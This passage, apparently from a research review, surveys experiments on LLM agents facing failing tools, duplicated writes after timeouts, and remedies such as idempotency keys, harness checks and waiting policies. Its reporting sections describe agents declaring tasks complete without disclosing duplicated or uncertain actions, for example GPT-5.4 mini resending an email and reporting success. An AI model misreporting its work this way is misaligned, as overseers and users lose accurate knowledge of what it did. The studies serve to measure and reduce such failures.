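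Most of the failed tasks were therefore solvable, but more time alone was not enough. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they misdiagnose the fault. That is probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully separate diagnosis from repair. The prompts allow a hint to specify which fields a call needs or how to convert a value, which is part of the repair. They also limit an agent without hints to one retry of each failed tool, so some of the gain from hints may come from lifting that limit.

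The hints helped much more than the detailed error messages in the Cypher experiment did, probably because they gave the agent information it had not worked out itself.

Outside these tests, agents often recover from errors without help. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents working with the business software ServiceNow, without inserted faults, and reports similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. This suggests that single errors seldom caused failure. Woo and colleagues mention another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which runs on production MCP servers and so includes their actual rate limits and format errors.

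Artificial faults can be much more frequent than real ones. In Bench2Robust, each call normally has a 40% chance of failing, up to five random failures per task. Chen and colleagues describe this as a deliberately severe test. Qwen3-4B passed 22% of customer-service tasks with a 40% chance of failure and 53% with a 5% chance.

### A memory of how tools fail

Chen and colleagues also tested a way to give agents better information before a fault occurs. Their tool memory is a block of text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, rules for recovery, and an estimate for each combination of tool and error:

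P = α / (α + β)

Here α and β are the numbers of tasks that succeeded and failed after that tool returned that error, plus starting values. A high P suggests that retrying is worthwhile, while a low P suggests switching if another tool has a good record. P isn't the probability that a particular retry will work, because the task may have succeeded or failed for other reasons.

On 402 customer-service tasks that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, the memory raised Qwen3-4B's success rate with faulty tools from 20% to 37%, without any change to the model. The same model passed 64% when the tools worked. Training the model on faulty tools raised its success rate to 26% without the memory and 41% with it.

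After each test task, the software updated the memory with the benchmark's record of whether the task had succeeded, an advantage the agent would lack in ordinary use. In a separate comparison, which included the training tasks, success rose from 23% to 42% with these updates and to 38% without them. Most of the benefit came from the fixed list of alternatives and rules. The estimates alone added less than two percentage points.

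The memory was most useful when the error was visible:

| Fault | Success without the memory | Success with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12% | 33% |
| Server error | 6% | 31% |
| Missing permission or login | 14% | 26% |
| Out-of-date result | 29% | 32% |
| Factual error in the result | 34% | 29% |

A list of errors helps an agent only with faults it has noticed, such as a timeout. Silent faults may need a check on the results themselves, such as the monitors that *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests on ToolMaze.

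### Retrying too much and giving up too soon

After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, with the highest rate after silent faults. Most of these calls had different arguments, and agents made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. Some of the repetition may be unrelated to the faults, since an agent moving several files, for example, could have good reason to call the same tool three times. Kraishan gives no rate for runs without faults, so the effect of the faults can't be separated from ordinary repetition.

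*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports a much higher rate of exact repetition than Kraishan. Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself exactly at least once in 30% to 45% of tasks, and in 67% when its search tool returned only the top result. Much of the difference may come from the paper's lower threshold of one repeat.

In ToolBench-X, the most common first response to a failed call was to retry the same tool. Agents did so in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Retrying works for a brief outage but not for a renamed field, and the models that retried most often weren't consistently better or worse at solving tasks.

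Tian and colleagues also classified the failed runs. The table shows two of their four categories for five of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures after continued calls | Failures after stopping early or giving an invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51% | 28% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 63% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% | 10% |
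| Kimi K2.6 | 21% | 30% | 29% |

Telling every agent to be more persistent might therefore help Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and make GPT-4o worse. The first category is also milder than it sounds, because Tian and colleagues set the boundaries at the median, three calls after the first error, and allowed only ten rounds per task. These runs are not comparable to those in which an agent makes the same useless call fifty times.

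A warning may also lead a model to stop when it could still recover. With ToolMaze's warning in its prompt, GPT-5.5 correctly stopped after a permanent visible fault in 86% of tasks with no alternative route. But it recovered in only 5% of tasks where a different sequence of tools could have replaced the broken one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered in 41% of those tasks, although it and the other models did less well than GPT-5.5 when there was no alternative. GPT-5.5 may have stopped whenever a tool was permanently unavailable, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

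### Stronger and weaker models

Zhu and colleagues compared the open-weight models in ToolMaze by size. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate with working tools rose by about 18 percentage points, while the recovery rate rose by about 5. The trend is based on six models from several families, which differ in more than size.

Model size also poorly predicts some of the largest differences in recovery. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55% of temporary silent faults and MiniMax-M2.7 from 10%, although the two were much closer with working tools, solving 69% and 56% of tasks. Recovery may be a partly separate skill from solving tasks when tools work.

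Bench2Robust shows that a high score with working tools does not guarantee a high score when tools fail. Scores fell in 69 of its 70 combinations of model and task set. On telephone-support tasks, GLM-4.7's score dropped from 89% to 68%. The largest drop was 47 points, for Qwen3-4B on one set of retail tasks.

Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed 9 percentage points fewer faults but changed their next step 10 points more often, and they reached the usual end state about equally often. In ToolBench-X, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 42% of tasks and the ordinary version 37%. With so few pairs of models and such different scores, these results don't establish whether longer reasoning helps.

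The harness may distort some comparisons too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a flaw in ToolMaze. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the history. The model could then reasonably treat the others as done and skip them. This could lower the scores of models that tend to write several calls at once, regardless of how well they handle faults.

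### Why duplicate writes go unpunished

ParaRecover shows how much a high completion rate can hide. Its agents completed between 89% and 95% of tasks, but no model averaged more than 69 out of 100 for the quality of its plans, diagnoses and repairs. A language model gave most of those marks, and its marks matched a person's exactly in 81% of the checks. Software calculated the mark for efficiency:

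E = *S* × min(1, *G*/*T*)

*S* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, *G* is the smallest number of rounds that the task needs, and *T* is the number the agent took. An agent that completes a three-round task in six rounds scores 0.5. This penalises wasted rounds, but an unnecessary charge lowers the score no more than an unnecessary search does, and doesn't lower it at all if the agent makes it in the same round as a useful call. Guan and colleagues also found that redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose for both models whose results they broke down by error type. A redundant call usually succeeds, so it produces no error message.

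ToolBench-X misses even more because it scores only the final answer. An agent that made the same booking twice before reaching the right answer would pass.

ToolMaze rewards retrying after any temporary fault, whether the tool reads or writes data. Its tools include one that books flights, and its instructions for creating silent faults include the example of a payment marked as completed but with no transaction number. If that fault is temporary, ToolMaze counts a second call as the correct recovery. With a real payment service, the second call could charge the customer twice. This can't happen in the simulator because it returns the false result instead of running the first call.

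Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Bench2Robust. In this benchmark, a call that returns a visible error has not run, so an agent can safely repeat a cancellation that timed out. They call this a simplifying assumption and do not simulate requests that fail after partly taking effect. Lost acknowledgements and late commits therefore can't occur after a timeout.

An agent that does well under these conditions may have learned a dangerous habit of retrying writes that appear to have failed. The tool memory includes an instruction to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else, with no exception for writes. The training reward penalizes repetition only from the third identical call, so an agent could make two identical charges to Acme without penalty.

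Kraishan's scoring is stricter because it compares the whole end state with that of a clean run. A second order for the same item would normally count as a failure to recover, but a missing order would get the same score, so the score can't show which mistake the agent made. The comparison may also miss a duplicate order that the agent later reversed, though an effect ledger would record it.

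## Experiments that count duplicated actions

LIMBO keeps an effect ledger, a record of every write that took effect, and hides it from the agent. Li used the ledger, rather than a language-model judge, to grade 25,930 episodes with nine recent models and three production harnesses.

### One timeout with two hidden outcomes

One LIMBO task asks the agent to announce a software release with one post on each of two social networks, then open a ticket and email a summary. Suppose the LinkedIn post times out in two matched runs. In one, LIMBO drops the request and publishes nothing. In the other, it publishes the post but loses the confirmation. The agent sees the same error in both runs, and the simulated clock moves forward by the same amount.

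LIMBO's list of LinkedIn posts has no lag, so an agent can check it to see whether its request went through. It should post again if the list is empty and move on if the post is there. Li tests both cases, which prevents an agent from getting full marks by always retrying, as it could if every request were dropped, or by never retrying, as it could if every request went through.

The other eleven task templates include billing several customers, refunding a duplicate charge and releasing software first to a test environment and then to customers. Across the templates, a fault can hit 34 or 35 different writes, and it hits the same call for every model. Li wrote twelve faults:

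| What the agent reads | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing ran, the write ran once, or it will run later (after a fixed or a variable delay) |
| Server error (500) | Nothing ran, or the write ran once |
| Timeout on a batch | Half of the items went in |
| Success | The write ran twice, because of redelivery |
| Brief overload, rate limit, lasting outage or renamed field | Nothing ran |

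The main experiment had 7,484 episodes and used all of these except the variable delay. The agents worked in a minimal harness that never retried on its own. They could wait, ask the simulated operator for help, and end the episode with a report giving a status and listing any operations they were unsure about.

### How often the agents duplicated a write

The six models that Li groups as frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement, 56% after a late commit, and 74% after a redelivery. The table gives the rates for each model. Its second column combines the three faults that an agent can resolve by checking the service immediately: a lost acknowledgement, a 500 error after a successful write, and a half-finished batch.

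| Model | Duplicates when a check can settle the matter | Duplicates after a late commit | Duplicates after redelivery | Exactly-once success over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
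| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

When the request had never run, the agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated an action in 0.6%, so their low duplication rate after lost acknowledgements doesn't come from refusing to retry. After the plain errors in the last row of the fault table, they duplicated an action in only 0.4% of episodes.

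The 500 errors are the clearest case of misread feedback in the experiment. When a write succeeds but returns a 500, the service is left in the same state as when the confirmation is lost, and only the message differs. Yet the frontier models' duplicate rate rose from 0.5% to 8%. For the two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 18% to 47%. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, read "500", immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed, although both emails had gone out. The models seem to have learned that a write may have succeeded despite a timeout, but they more often take a server error to mean that nothing happened.

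Eight of the nine models have almost the same rate under redelivery because they receive no error to respond to. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes are neither idempotent nor protected by a key. Tasks with more billing and fewer emails would give a lower figure for the same models.

The late-commit figures separate the models only roughly. The margins of error are wide because there are only twelve templates, and episodes built on the same template tend to turn out alike. Li's 95% interval is 13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5, so those two probably differ. The order of the models in between is much less certain. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it had a separate, smaller quota and finished only 87% of its episodes.

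### How a careful check leads to a second post

Li prints the steps two agents took when the LinkedIn post committed late. Claude Opus 5.5 received a timeout, listed the latest posts and sent the announcement again, this time successfully. It then listed the posts once more, opened the ticket, sent the email and reported that it had finished. The original post also went up, ninety seconds after the agent first sent it.

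GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts, but it asked the operator instead of posting again. By the time the operator answered, the original post had appeared, so the announcement went out only once.

Most agents in the late-commit episodes sent the write again. Li counts 297 episodes in which they did so within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those ended with a duplicate. Many of the rest probably involved a write that was idempotent or carried a key. In another 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every one ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these involved a list that lags. The agents had waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error, as in the earlier example of the email to Acme's finance team.

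The 123 episodes include only those in which the agent repeated the write, so they leave out any agent that waited, found its post and left it alone. We therefore can't conclude from them that waiting is worse than rushing. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly one post.

### Why a missing check did less harm

One of LIMBO's social networks, X, offers no list of posts, so an agent can't look up whether a post went through. It would be natural to expect the most duplicates there. Among the frontier models, the result was the opposite:

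| Kind of write | Duplicates when the write ran or was still to run |
|---|---|
| Idempotent | 0.0% |
| Accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
| No key, and no way to check | 13% |
| No key, with an up-to-date list | 28% |
| No key, with a list that lags | 31% |

The agents asked the operator in 87% of episodes when they had no way to check. When they had a list, they checked it in 96% of episodes if it was up to date and in 89% if it lagged. An empty list then led them to send the write again.

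A lagging list can cause duplicates even without late commits. Li looked only at cases where the write had already happened but its acknowledgement was lost, and where the agent checked the list before resending. Agents duplicated 13.4% of these writes when the list lagged and 0.8% when it was up to date.

The 13% figure depends heavily on LIMBO's perfectly reliable operator and is based on a single kind of write, posting to X. A company whose staff guess or take a day to reply would benefit less from an agent that asks. Still, the comparison shows that the agents recognised their uncertainty when they had nothing to consult, but not when they had a tool that looked authoritative.

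Li took the idea of matched pairs from an earlier experiment, Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which built them from 81 software-engineering templates. By Li's account, Sun's five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. That rate is hard to compare with the frontier models' 0.5%, because an agent without a status query has nothing to check, so its choice between retrying and stopping is close to a guess. Sun also left out lagging reads and half-finished writes, so the experiment could not show a check misleading an agent.

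### What the words "exactly once" were doing

Every LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. Few real users would add that, and it could make the agents unusually careful, so Li reran the same episodes without the sentence on six models.

For faults where a check can show whether the action went through, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. The weaker models accounted for most of this increase, going from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. After late commits, the rate across all six models rose from 58% to 71%. The rate after redelivery hardly changed (74% to 75%), as expected for a fault that the agent never notices. The rates in the main experiment are therefore probably lower than they would be under ordinary instructions, especially for the weaker models.

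The tool descriptions had a similar effect. When Li deleted every statement about lag and consistency from them in a smaller set of episodes, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Agents evidently use this information when they have it.

After an ambiguous fault, the agents repeated an email or comment, which cannot be undone, without checking in 9.6% of episodes. They repeated a reversible write without checking in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the agents took more care with irreversible actions.

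### Reports that hide the duplicate

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate. Agents reported 90% of these episodes as completed, and in 80% of the 1,279 they also listed no operation as uncertain.

The agents weren't necessarily lying. After a redelivery, the agent has read a success message and knows of no duplicate to report. Claude Opus 5.5 even checked LinkedIn after its second post, but the original hadn't arrived yet, so it saw no duplicate. It had also read a timeout, though, and never learned what happened to that request. An agent can report a request whose outcome it doesn't know, and LIMBO's final report has a place for this.

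*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes Rubicon, a project on agents that resume after a crash, which found the same gap. In its 30 live runs, agents reported completion without revealing that some actions had been duplicated. Rubicon also showed that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a widely used test of conversational agents, accepts a duplicated refund, so the benchmark result would confirm the agent's mistaken report.

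### When the harness resends before the model can choose

In LIMBO's main experiment, the model decides whether to retry. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when software controls retries instead. The benchmark also records every effect. It runs each task twice from the same starting point, once without a fault and once with one, so that a model's inability to do the task isn't counted as poor recovery.

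The main study used two small Llama models on 12 tasks, with a lost acknowledgement in every faulty run. The models completed 83.5% of the undisturbed runs. When they completed an undisturbed run, they completed the matching faulty run without duplicates or omissions only 46.7% of the time. In the simplest setup, naive retry, the software resends any failed call up to three times. This setup produced a duplicate in 53% of trials. On five tasks whose services had no protection, there were 400 duplicates in 400 trials.

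Stronger models did no better. With naive retry, Sah and colleagues found duplicates in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. In LIMBO, where Gemini 3.8 Flash could check before it acted, it duplicated 14% of writes on the faults that a check can settle. The tasks differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its cause is fairly clear. With naive retry, the harness sent the request again before the model could check.

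Next, the software attached a key to every write. Duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the 12 services honoured the keys. Those three had no duplicates. In a follow-up with Gemini and GLM, Sah and colleagues made all 12 services honour keys. Duplicates disappeared, and successful recovery rose from 33% to 97%. In most of the remaining failures, the model returned an empty or unusable response before calling any tool, so retries were not the cause.

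In four tasks where a fault could interrupt the job partway, neither naive retry nor idempotency keys recovered any runs. A key stops a single call from taking effect twice, but it does not repair a partly finished job. In the Git task, for example, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next command. Checking before retrying recovered about a quarter of the runs, all of them in the cloud deployment task. Li's proof that keys are sufficient assumes that the service resumes an interrupted batch, which these services did not do.

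In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), the service also determined the result. Three simpler versions of the paper's system each repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials with a lost or delayed response. The totals were identical because one operation in the mix had a precondition that no longer held after it had run, so the second attempt failed harmlessly whichever version sent it.

### Model, harness or tool contract

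These experiments bear on a dispute about who should prevent duplicate actions. If better models learn to check before they retry, builders can wait for better models. If the harness, the software around the model, causes or prevents most duplicates, builders should change it. If no amount of checking is enough, the companies that run the services have to change their tool contracts.

Li estimated how much each factor contributes by fitting a statistical model that predicts which episodes contain a duplicate. Each factor's share is its average contribution to the quality of that prediction. Li varied the harness only in a separate experiment, which ran GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI alongside the minimal harness.

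| Factor | Main experiment, a check can settle it | Main experiment, a check can't | Harness experiment, a check can settle it | Harness experiment, a check can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 42% | 88% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Harness | not varied | not varied | 3% | 0% |

The shares depend on what Li chose to vary. The model matters less in the harness experiment partly because all the models there are strong, and the contract would have had no share if Li had tested only one kind. Li also split the faults into two groups after collecting the data. The analysis planned in advance pooled them and gave the model a 9% share, the contract 36% and the type of fault 56%. The split is reasonable because the proofs predict it, but it is exploratory, as is the test without the "exactly once" sentence.

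The best evidence that the model matters is the 0.5% duplicate rate after lost acknowledgements. The newest models pass that test while older and cheaper ones fail it, so newer models have probably solved much of that problem. GPT-6 Astra's 25% rate after late commits suggests that a better model can also avoid some of the harder duplicates, but it does so by asking someone or leaving the write alone, because it can't finish the job safely on its own without a key. All nine models ran through one gateway at its default settings, including how long they reasoned, so other settings might change their ranking.

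The harness can matter more than Li's small shares suggest. With the same models, the three production harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of episodes, and the minimal one in 26%. Sah and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between calling tools directly and using LangGraph. But in both studies, the harnesses being compared handled retries in much the same way. Li gave them the same instructions and, where possible, only LIMBO's tools. The harness therefore matters little when it leaves the decision to retry to the model, but it can do a lot of damage when it resends writes by itself, as naive retry shows.

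A harness can also help prevent duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* recommends a wrapper that checks whether a write succeeded before it allows a retry, but notes that without keys a "small window" for duplicates remains. In LIMBO, agents that made the same check themselves fell into that window after most late commits, so it isn't always small. Gopnal Swamy (2026) argues in *IdempotencyBench* that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the calls, not on prompting. That benchmark also keeps a hidden ledger, but its reported results come from scripted agents. According to Li, these results confirm that a changed key gives no protection. Scripted agents can't show how often a language model would change a key, however. In Rubicon, agents resuming after a crash had made up a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries. Rubicon's solution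 is to let the software control the identifier, which is an argument for using a harness even where the service supports keys.

The evidence for changing the tool contract is the strongest of the three because it comes from a direct intervention as well as a comparison. Duplicates disappeared in UndoBench when every service honoured keys, and Li saw a large drop after a similar change. Both studies used simulated services with deliberately inserted faults, so they can show that keys work under those conditions, but not how many real charges commit late or arrive twice. If late commits are rare at a particular company, a careful model may already prevent most of its duplicates.

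The contract is also the part that an agent's builder can change least often. In LIMBO's ordinary version, two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key, which Li suspects is more than many real services offer. Frontier models put a key on 98% of the writes that accepted one, without being told to. For the other nine kinds, whoever runs the mail server, ticket system or social network decides whether to accept keys.

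## Trials of remedies for duplicated actions and silent failures

Builders who can't change a tool contract can still change the agent's instructions, add checks to the harness or have the agent ask a person. Li tested several of these remedies in LIMBO with four models, giving each model the same tasks and faults under every remedy. The table shows exactly-once success for each model and the average cost per task.

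| Remedy | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Tool calls | Simulated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Automatic retries after timeouts, server errors and rate limits | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Automatic retries after rate limits and overloads only | 80% | 77% | 74% | 59% | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Advice in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% | 9.3 | 1.6 |
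| A request to reflect after each error | 78% | 77% | 71% | 58% | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| A check before each retry | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| A guard that combines several measures | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 8.6 | 1.6 |

### Automatic retries

Many network clients automatically resend failed calls. In Li's first remedy, the harness does the same, retrying up to three times before the model sees any result. Averaged over the four models, this cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because every lost acknowledgement led to a duplicated action. The three stronger models all scored 51%, since the harness resent the call before they could check whether it had already worked.

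Automatic retries did the most harm, but by most other measures they were the best remedy in the table. With them, the agents finished every task, made fewer tool calls and took less than half the time. A team that tracked only those measures would choose automatic retries.

Retrying only after rate limits and overloads caused no such damage, because the service had refused those requests before acting on them. It didn't raise success much either, because the agents already handled these errors well. A weaker model can gain more from such retries. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) ran agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, open one issue, write a report and verify the result. When GPT-4o mini hit rate limits, one automatic retry raised the number of fully successful runs from 21 to 46 out of 48. Giving the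 model another turn worked equally well.

### Advice in the prompt

Li advises agents that an action may have taken effect despite a timeout or a server error, and tells them to check before repeating a write, allow for lag and reuse keys. If an agent can't confirm that an irreversible action failed, Li tells it to ask a person or report the uncertainty. With this advice, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash gained eight points and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained three, but the other two models gained nothing. The advice might help more under ordinary instructions, because the instructions for every LIMBO task already say to perform each action exactly once.

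Gupta's main experiment, with 1,944 planned runs, separated the effect of advice from the effect of an extra turn. If an agent tried to finish with steps unfinished, the software sent it a message and gave it one more turn. The neutral message only invited the agent to keep or revise its answer. The other listed the unfinished steps, gave instructions on verifying and retrying, and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

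The success rate with the advice was 8.33 percentage points lower than with the neutral message for GPT-4o mini, the same for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.06 points higher for GPT-4.1. Some runs of the last two models never produced a usable result, so the advice could have slightly helped or harmed either of them.

The result for GPT-4o mini is clearer. It succeeded only with the neutral message in 20 matched pairs of runs, and only with the advice in two. Those 20 failures all involved rate limits lasting one or five seconds. Each time, the agent made no further tool call after receiving the advice and reported that a rate limit had stopped it. The closing sentence of the advice may have encouraged it to give up, though Gupta's follow-up tests did not isolate a cause. Xu and Wu saw similar behaviour when an error message advised agents to wait before retrying.

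In a separate experiment, a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with the advice than without it in 17 matched pairs, and better in none. All 17 losses occurred during bursts of server errors.

Gupta later tried a revised policy that gave the agent the software's information about the agent's earlier calls and advice on what to do next. On six new task instances, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 with a neutral message. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost no room to improve, because they already completed the recoverable cases without the advice.

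This gain may not carry over to Acme's timeout. When Gupta hid the response to a successful write from the agent, the surrounding software still received it and could pass on the result. When an acknowledgement is actually lost, the software doesn't receive it either, so it has no more information than the agent.

### Checking before a retry

A harness can make the check itself instead of asking the model to do it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that works like this:

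1. It sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is ambiguous, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended change has happened.
3. If the change has happened, it returns a success.
4. If the change has not happened, it sends the call again with the same key.
5. If the check is inconclusive, it does not resend the call.

The check has to cover the whole change. A check that only looked for an invoice record would accept one with the amount missing.

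Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent activates a customer's account and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. They compared an agent that retried directly with one that used the wrapper, running each 25 times per task at each of three fault levels. The table gives the chance of each fault and the share of runs with a duplicate, first for direct retries and then for the wrapper.

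| Fault level | Timeout | Out-of-date read | Partial write | Conflict | Duplicates, customer task | Duplicates, invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

At the high level, the wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. But the comparison favours the wrapper, because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. With so few runs, the reductions on the customer task at the low and medium levels could be due to chance.

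In a separate test, a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full one. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for direct retries. Most of the benefit therefore came from not resending actions that had already succeeded.

Li's version of this remedy in LIMBO changed exactly-once success by no more than three points for any model, and the strong models were already checking on their own. Sah and colleagues found a much larger effect in UndoBench, where software otherwise resends failed calls automatically. On four workflows with a lost acknowledgement, checking before resending raised the rate of successful recovery from 43% to 75%. When the fault occurred before anything had run, recovery was about 77% with or without the check.

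These results are consistent with each other if a check helps mainly by replacing blind retries. Adding a second check of the same kind to an agent that already checks brings little benefit.

### A guard that made a strong model worse

Besides the check, Li's guard attaches idempotency keys wherever the service accepts them and repeats a check after the documented lag. If it cannot check a non-idempotent write, it blocks the repeat and asks the model to consult the operator. It also adds a note telling the model that the outcome is unknown. All this takes fewer than 200 lines of code.

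The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, level with the stronger models. But GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with it overall and much worse after late commits, where its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

The note, which told the model that the guard would verify before any identical retry, seems to be responsible. Without the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator, its safest option, in 12% of late-commit episodes and checked and then retried in 59%. With the guard, it asked in 3% and checked and then retried in 88%. The guard's check could not detect the original action while the request was still in progress, so it found nothing and allowed the retry.

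Li recommends either attaching keys without comment or telling the model that the outcome is unknown, without promising to resolve it. But the note doesn't harm every model. When Li removed it for the two models that gained most from the guard, their duplicate rate stayed at 36%.

Even with a stricter guard that rejected every action that might do harm, the agent would need a safe way to finish. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built software that tracks every hidden situation that fits the evidence. It rejects an action that would break a rule in any of those situations, much as RetryBench's rule does. It counts a task as safely completed only if the available evidence establishes this and no pending request could undo it.

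Two models worked on 58 matched cases under this software. When they received only the evidence, they safely completed 9. When a planner also recommended the next action, they completed 30 and proposed 272 actions instead of 399. Neither setup caused new violations, because the same check blocked unsafe actions in both.

The planner had information that a real harness would lack, including a list of every possible outcome of present and future requests. In a separate test without language models, a planner and three simpler programs each completed 28 of 37 cases, so the models may have benefited from receiving any sensible recommendation rather than from elaborate planning.

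### Asking a person

LIMBO's operator can look up what happened to a failed write, so asking a person is a powerful remedy there. Li also tried an operator who never answered. The duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered, so the agents did not guess more often when they got no reply. But a low duplicate rate doesn't mean the work got done, because if Acme's charge never ran and nobody replies, Acme still owes the money.

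In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen and colleagues gave coding agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a person. The agents met evidence of the obstacle at about the same point with or without the tool, after 7.5 steps on average. The tool reduced the number of further calls that GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol made before stopping from between 10 and 11 to between 1.6 and 4.2. The benefit varied between model families. The agents faced lasting obstacles, not writes whose outcome was uncertain, so the experiment shows that a handover tool can reduce wasted effort but not that it prevents duplicated actions.

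The person also needs a better source of information than the agent has, because an operator who looks at the same empty list of charges can make the same mistake. For Acme, a useful handover would include the time of the request, the invoice number, any key the agent sent and the checks it has already made. The billing company could then check whether the request is still in its queue.

### Waiting for a late request

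Li tested waiting as a remedy. When a write's outcome was uncertain, the harness held any repeat until an assumed time limit, plus any documented lag, had passed since the original request. It then checked whether the original write had appeared and sent the repeat only if it had not.

The table shows results only for late commits, first with every request taking effect after 90 seconds and then with delays between 40 seconds and two hours.

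| Assumed limit on the delay | Success, 90-second delay | Minutes per task | Success, varying delay | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting policy | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | not tested | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
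| Keys on every write, no waiting | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting works very well if the service guarantees a short limit. With a two-minute limit, waiting beat keys as the agents actually used them and took less than a minute longer than an ordinary run. Underestimating the limit by 30 seconds removed nearly all the benefit.

When the delay varied, even an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the requests. Li also simulated an ideal policy that was given each request's landing time in advance and waited exactly until then. It reached 99%, but the average task took 19.5 minutes. That may be acceptable for an invoice, but it probably isn't for an alert to an engineer during an outage.

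### Keys on every write

Li also made a version of LIMBO in which every non-idempotent write accepts an idempotency key, and explained the new option in each tool's description. The agents received no other help, yet they attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates, ordinary services | Duplicates, keys on every write | Duplicates, keys and the guard |
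|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after a successful write | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The late commits show why some duplicates remained. Agents retried 432 such writes with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first request had carried no key, and 68% of those ended with a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two more cases, and both produced duplicates.

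Keys also cut the average task time in the late-commit experiment from 2.9 minutes to 0.9, because agents no longer had to investigate what had happened. In each of four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes with ordinary services and in none when every write accepted a key.

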